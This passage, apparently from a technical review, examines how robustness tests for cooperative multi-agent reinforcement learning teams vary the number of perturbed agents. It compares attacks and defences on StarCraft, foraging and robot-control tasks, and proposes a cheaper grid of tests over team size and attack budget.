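| FGSM, a one-step gradient attack on one random agent | 0 | 30 |
| Wolfpack, one sequence | 10 | 0 |
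| MARTA's test at p = 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| One unit disabled | 30 | 0 |
| Interaction-breaking attack | 30 | 120, or 240 if it masks both groups |

The random attack and Wolfpack replace about the same number of actions, and the random attack also adds noise to observations. Yet in Lee and colleagues' tests with eight marines, QMIX won 83.0 per cent of battles under the random attack and 14.6 per cent under Wolfpack. The amount of perturbation can't explain that gap, so it must come from the choice of agents, moments and actions. This is consistent with an experiment in the Wolfpack paper, in which an adversary that picked both the follow-up agents and the attack steps at random did less harm than the full method.

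The interaction-breaking attack replaces three times as many actions as Wolfpack and also masks information at every step, so its greater harm is not evidence that mutual information is a better guide than team value. A fairer comparison would limit it to ten replaced actions without masking, or give Wolfpack enough sequences to replace 30 actions.

### Defences under scopes they were not trained on

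Lee and colleagues ran most of these tests on the same QMIX-based teams. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged here over the six maps in their results. In the last column, every allied unit starts with 20 per cent less health.

| Trained against | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled | All units weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (QMIX) | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 | 24 |
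| FGSM | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 | 33 | 33 |
| EGA (ROMANCE) | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 | 37 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 | 47 |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 55 |

WALL again did better than ROMANCE under EGA, on five of the six maps. But it did no better than ROMANCE when one unit stopped working for the whole battle. A team that has learned to cope with a few bad steps by several members can apparently still depend on each member recovering. The duration of an attack may therefore matter as much as the number of agents attacked. On the two largest maps, Lee and colleagues also tested teams with two units disabled. WALL won 50 and 27 per cent of these battles and ROMANCE won 33 and 14 per cent, so training against attacks on several agents did help there.

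IBAL transferred most widely and did worse than WALL only under the Wolfpack attack. Its success with a disabled unit is not very surprising, because on the smallest maps its training attack often takes over one agent for an entire episode. Disabling two units is a harder test of transfer, and there IBAL had win rates of 71 and 58 per cent on the two largest maps.

IBAL's lead over WALL shrinks from 42 points when one unit is disabled to about 9 when all units are weaker. Weakening every unit does not tamper with the agents' observations or choices of action, but it may make some battles unwinnable. With three marines, no defence won more than 6 per cent of battles.

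## What current robustness benchmarks and papers test

Lee and colleagues tested the same teams under attacks on one agent, several agents and all agents. Most evaluations use only one scope, or change another factor at the same time as the scope.

### Scope that changes with the type of attack

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents MARLSafe, a framework that combines three tests. The state test uses a one-step gradient attack that shifts each observation feature by 0.05 to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The description does not specify how many agents receive false observations. The action test replaces only the first agent with a "traitor" trained to lower the team's reward. The third test flips the sign of the highest 10 per cent of rewards during training. This test cannot target a single agent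 when the team shares one reward, and it tests the training process rather than a finished policy.

The scope of an attack may change along with the type of perturbation. On one StarCraft map, where eleven marines fight eleven others, the ranking of two teams seems to change too. Each result comes from 32 battles.

| Team | Wins, state test | Reward, state test | Wins, action test | Reward, action test |
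|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0% | 9.76 | 6.25% | 9.88 |
| MAPPO | 31.25% | 14.62 | 0% | 10.53 |

MAPPO wins more battles than QMIX in the state test and fewer in the action test, but this reversal is not convincing. QMIX's 6.25 per cent win rate in the action test is only two battles, and if the teams were equally good, two wins would both go to the same team about half the time. MAPPO also earns more reward in both tests.

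In the action test, a team of ten loyal marines and one traitor almost always lost. By comparison, ten marines trained as a team beat eleven opponents almost every time. The traitor apparently did more harm than its absence would have done, though the comparison is inexact because the ten loyal marines had trained as part of a team of eleven.

### Tests that reach every agent

Two 2026 papers perturb every agent on the team. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) trains teams in StarCraft-like battles to cope with unfamiliar opponents. Its method, LEICA, gives agents extra reward for changes that are likely to influence how opponents respond. One additional test replaces each team member's action, with probability p, with a random valid one. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over five tasks.

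| p | LEICA, familiar opponents | MAPPO, familiar opponents | LEICA, new opponents | MAPPO, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 32.0 | 18.4 |
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LEICA's lead against familiar opponents shrinks from 22 points to 8 at p = 0.1, and there is no significant difference at p = 0.4. These averages combine teams of three to ten agents. At p = 0.1, at least one agent acts randomly in 27 per cent of steps for a team of three Stalkers and 65 per cent for a team of ten marines. Making one of the ten marines act randomly at every step would keep the average at one random action per step and test whether LEICA's lead depends on how many agents are perturbed.

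The noise may also have been present during training, since Kim and colleagues wanted to know how it affects the predictions behind LEICA's extra rewards, which LEICA uses only in training. If the noise was present then, the scores do not measure the robustness of a fixed policy.

Kim and colleagues also built M3PPO, the MAPPO-based version of M3DDPG that the Byzantine paper's comparison lacked. M3PPO won 40 per cent of battles against familiar opponents and 15 per cent against new ones. MAPPO did better, winning 61 and 35 per cent. But the random-action test included only LEICA and MAPPO, so it is still unclear whether M3PPO's training helps when teammates act wrongly.

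*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tests disturbances that come from the environment. In one test, the agents control a building's heating and cooling, and train in one climate and season before facing others. When both climate and season changed, robust training raised the normalised reward from 0.440 to 0.627 with VDN and from 0.478 to 0.520 with QMIX. In a separate StarCraft test, Qu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to every agent's view of the enemies' positions. If the game's usual scaling applies, that standard deviation equals 6.75 units of distance, which is more than the weapons' range of 6.

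Qu and colleagues argue that the robustness of the whole system is what matters. If each agent prepares for the environment that is worst for itself, the agents may prepare for different environments and choose actions that do not fit together. Their method instead has all agents prepare for the environment that is worst for the team. This is a reason to measure harm by the team's reward, but not to disturb every agent, since the team's reward can also be used to judge a takeover of one robot.

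Their theory can nevertheless be used to compare scopes. One version of the method prepares for every environment of the form

P = (1−ρ)·P_0 + ρ·ν

where P_0 is the normal probability distribution of what happens next, ν is any other distribution, and ρ sets how far the environment may depart from normal. An adversary that replaces one agent's action with probability ε leaves the outcome normal with probability 1−ε, so ρ = ε is enough to cover its effect on the next state. If it does this independently to m agents, they all act normally with probability (1−ε)^m, and ρ must be 1−(1−ε)^m. Covering one agent at ε = 0.2 therefore takes ρ = 0.2, but covering five agents at ε = 0.1 takes ρ = 0.41. These values are calculated here from the formula and ignore any direct effect of the actions on the current reward.

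Training a team to withstand the wider attack makes it give less weight to future rewards. Qu and colleagues assume that the worst outcome has a value of zero, so the robust training update multiplies the discount factor γ by 1−ρ. With γ = 0.99, a reward five steps away normally counts for 95 per cent of an immediate one. It counts for 31 per cent at ρ = 0.2 and only 7 per cent at ρ = 0.41. This short-sightedness fits the StarCraft results, where a small ρ improved the win rate under noise and a large one lowered it.

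### From one agent to the whole team

Andam and colleagues perturb all agents by default but also test perturbing subsets, with the same ε per agent. Their 22 tasks include foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. They design the attacks to make the agents disagree about their surroundings. In StarCraft, for example, a team can't concentrate its fire if each marine sees a different enemy as the weakest.

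The Misalign attack trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for the perturbations that maximise the prediction error

(1/N)·Σ_i ‖f(o_−i + δ_−i) − (o_i + δ_i)‖²

where o_−i contains all observations except agent i's. To attack only m agents, it picks those whose observations the network predicts best, on the assumption that they contain the information the team shares most widely. The Hadamard attack cannot read any observations. It adds +ε or −ε to the features in patterns that are perpendicular for every two agents, and it picks its victims at random.

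Andam and colleagues found that in several foraging and warehouse tasks, Hadamard did more harm than Misalign when every agent was attacked, but Misalign did more harm as m, the number of agents attacked, fell. Because the two attacks also choose victims differently, they tried Hadamard perturbations on the agents that Misalign would pick. On average, this lowered reward by a further 11.5 percentage points of its normal level in foraging and about 6 in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks.

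Individual results vary widely around the averages. In a foraging task where three agents must collect each item together, choosing the victims this way at ε = 0.25 increased the loss by 4 points with one victim and by 58 with two. In a task with ten marines, it reduced the loss by 2 points with seven victims at ε = 0.15.

The foraging task covers attacks on one, two and all three agents at equal ε, which is roughly what a comparison of scopes requires. But the subset tests compare attacks on a given trained team, so they do not show whether the robustness ranking of two teams would reverse as m rises. Andam and colleagues trained both MAPPO and QMIX teams for foraging and StarCraft, and running the subset tests on both would help answer that question.

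Their main score, the interquartile mean, is also poorly suited to random victims because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. Suppose a team of five fails completely when one particular agent is attacked and loses nothing otherwise. If the test picks one victim at random for each of 50 episodes, about ten episodes fail. The interquartile mean discards the lowest twelve or so and may show no loss, while the ordinary mean falls by 20 per cent.

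Measuring only reward can also miss delays caused by an attack. The Misalign attack made episodes in one foraging task up to 286 per cent longer. Andam and colleagues recommend measuring episode length because an attack may waste time and energy even if the team eventually finishes.

### What counts as one agent

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit with more than sixty tasks, including twelve in which cooperating agents control different joints of a robot. The toolkit can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, at every step or at intervals. The paper mentions both a single malfunctioning leg and noise in all the legs as threats to a four-legged robot.

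How many agents a broken leg affects depends on how designers divide the robot. On a four-legged robot with two joints per leg, a broken leg affects one of four agents if each agent controls a leg, two of eight if each controls a joint, and half of one agent's joints if two agents control four joints each. A test that perturbs "one agent" at the same ε can therefore disturb an eighth of the robot's joints or half of them. Comparisons between teams that divide the robot differently should hold the physical fault constant instead of the number of perturbed agents, m.

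Robust Gymnasium's documentation gives little guidance on choosing which agents to perturb. Its page *Robust Multi-Agent Tasks* lists perturbations of state, action and reward. The sample program there, for a robot with eight agents, sets the type of perturbation but has no separate field for choosing which agents to perturb, although the general settings it loads could include one. The program then passes the ordinary actions to the simulator without the perturbation settings it prepared, so users who copy it should check that any perturbation takes place.

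Gu and colleagues use MAPPO and a version of it with independent learners as their multi-agent baselines. They distinguish disturbances present in both training and testing from those present only in testing. They usually report performance in the original environment, which does not show how much reward the team earns during a disturbance.

### A sample of evaluations

The table lists these evaluations and the earlier ones that disturb members of a trained team. It leaves out attacks through opponents and bystanders.

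| Work | Agents perturbed | Adversary and budget per agent | Choice of victims | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe, state test | Not specified | Gradient attack, 0.05 | Not specified | Wins, reward |
| MARLSafe, action test | 1 | Learned, full control | First agent | Wins, reward |
| Gu and colleagues (toolkit) | Not specified in sample program | Random, adversarial or environmental | Not specified in sample program | Performance in original environment |
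| Andam and colleagues | All or a subset | Misalign or Hadamard, various ε | By predictability or random | Interquartile mean reward |
| Kim and colleagues | All | Random actions, 0.1 to 0.4 | – | Wins |
| Qu and colleagues | All | New climate or season, or Gaussian noise | – | Reward, wins |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | Learned, false observations | One Stalker | Wins, reward |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 1 | Learned, full control | Mostly first agent | Reward |
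| Byzantine paper | 1 | Learned, full control | Each in turn | Mean reward |
| Pham and colleagues | Chosen subset | Model-based, false observations | Searched, random or fixed | Loss of reward |
| Zhou and Liu | 1 or more | Action search, 0.1 | Searched | Wins, reward |
| Li and colleagues, empirical study | 1 or all | Random, greedy or learned; mostly 0.2 or 0.1 | Not specified | Reward |
| Li and colleagues, vulnerable-agent paper | 4 to 72% of the team | Learned, 0.3 to full control | Searched | Reward |
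| Zhu and colleagues | 1 to 3 of 6 | MinMax, 0.06 in the hand task | Random | Reward, safety cost |
| *Adaptive Perturbation* paper | 1 | Black-box attack | Selected | Wins |
| Wolfpack paper | 1, then its helpers | Lowest-value actions, full control | Random, then predicted | Wins |
| Lee and colleagues | 1, 2, a group or all | Several attacks | Random | Wins |
| Mguni and colleagues | 1, or several at once | Failures with probability p | Fixed or random | Reward |
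| *Temporal Attack* paper | 1 | Temporal attack | One Stalker | Loss of reward |

The table covers 17 works, excluding the toolkit. At least six test the same teams with different numbers of perturbed agents: Andam et al., Zhou and Liu, Zhu et al., Lee et al., and both papers by Li et al. Five of these include comparisons at a fixed budget per agent. The sixth, the empirical study, does not, but it is the only one designed to compare perturbing one agent with perturbing all of them. None of the 17 appears to hold the summed budget mε fixed by design.

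Worst-victim scores for teams are equally rare. Pham and colleagues look for the most harmful fixed victims, but only to evaluate their attack, and the Byzantine paper averages its scores over its victims.

This sample includes many papers because they bear on scope, so it probably overstates how often researchers vary the number of perturbed agents. Andam and colleagues compare earlier attacks in a table by the attacker's knowledge and by whether the attack changes observations, actions, rewards or the environment, but not by how many agents it reaches.

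### Matching the test to the expected failure

One view is that a test should match the failure its designers expect. A falsified positioning signal affects every robot that relies on it, whereas a hijacking may affect only one. If designers know which of these their robots will face, they learn little from testing the other. Matching also keeps the test realistic, because a fault may plausibly give an attacker full control of one robot but not of every robot.

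A test can perturb the right number of agents and still be a poor match for the real fault if it gets the correlation between their errors wrong. A false positioning signal may shift every robot's estimate in the same direction, while noise is usually independent across agents. Suppose two robots must meet at a target, and each estimates its location with an error of standard deviation σ along one axis. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the error is shared, there is no gap, and the robots meet, though perhaps in the wrong place. An all-agent test with independent noise can therefore overestimate the harm from a shared fault when success depends on the robots meeting, and underestimate it when the robots could have averaged out independent errors.

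The opposing view is that designers can't foresee every failure, and that a defence against one may not work against another. The four-legged robot, for example, could suffer either a broken leg or noise in every leg. An attacker can also choose how many agents to attack, and Andam and colleagues suggest that attacking fewer lowers the risk of detection. The results for WALL and IBAL showed that some defences transfer between scopes much better than others.

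The expected failure is more useful for weighting the scores than for deciding which tests to leave out. Suppose a shared sensor fault costs team A 5 points and team B 15, while a hijacking costs A 60 points and B 20. If a proportion q of failures are hijackings, the average losses are

A: 5 + 55q
B: 15 + 5q

A is better when q is below 0.2, and B is better above that. The designers only need a rough idea of whether hijackings make up more than a fifth of failures. If they had tested only for the sensor fault, they would have chosen A without learning that the choice depended on q.

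The case for matching the attack to the likely failures is stronger in training than in testing. An extra test only takes more compute, but training a team for an unlikely failure can make it perform worse in the likely ones, as large values of ρ did in Qu and colleagues' StarCraft experiment. But they also found that robust training sometimes improved performance in the original environment.

### A cheaper set of tests

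Li and colleagues recommended testing both scopes after a study of 82,620 experiments, but a tester with a few trained teams needs far fewer. Testing every subset of agents would still take many episodes. Eight agents form 255 subsets, so testing each one at three budgets, with 50 episodes per budget, takes 38,250 episodes per team. Learned attacks would need 765 adversaries, one for each subset at each budget.

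Testing only a few values of m takes less compute. The table shows such a design for eight agents, with random or greedy observation attacks. The three middle columns give the summed budget mε.

| Agents perturbed (m) | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Victims | Episodes per budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Each agent, 50 episodes | 400 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | New random pair each episode | 200 |
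| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | New random group each episode | 200 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | All | 200 |

Including 200 unperturbed episodes, the total is 3,200, about a twelfth of the full number. Because both m and ε double from one setting to the next, the same runs support three comparisons. Each column shows the effect of perturbing more agents at equal ε, and each row shows the effect of a larger ε. Along each diagonal, the summed budget mε stays the same, so mε = 0.2, for example, appears with one, two and four victims.

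All teams should face the same victims and starting conditions. The first row gives the average single-victim score and the worst one, with the worst measured again on fresh episodes. If the teams rank in the same order throughout the table, there is little reason to test more scopes at these budgets. If the order changes between two settings, the extra episodes should go there. With 200 episodes, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small changes in order may be due to chance.

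Action attacks can use budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which still double at each step and include full control. Designers who expect a shared sensor fault can repeat the last row of the table with the same error for every agent. Learned attacks can be limited to the table's four corners, with one or eight victims at the smallest or largest budget. This means training four adversaries per team instead of 765, though the victim whose perturbation does the most damage under a greedy attack may not be the same under a learned one.

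Attacking randomly chosen groups of agents can still leave undetected a rare combination that makes the team fail. In 200 draws, a particular group of four comes up only about three times, which is too few to estimate that group's score.
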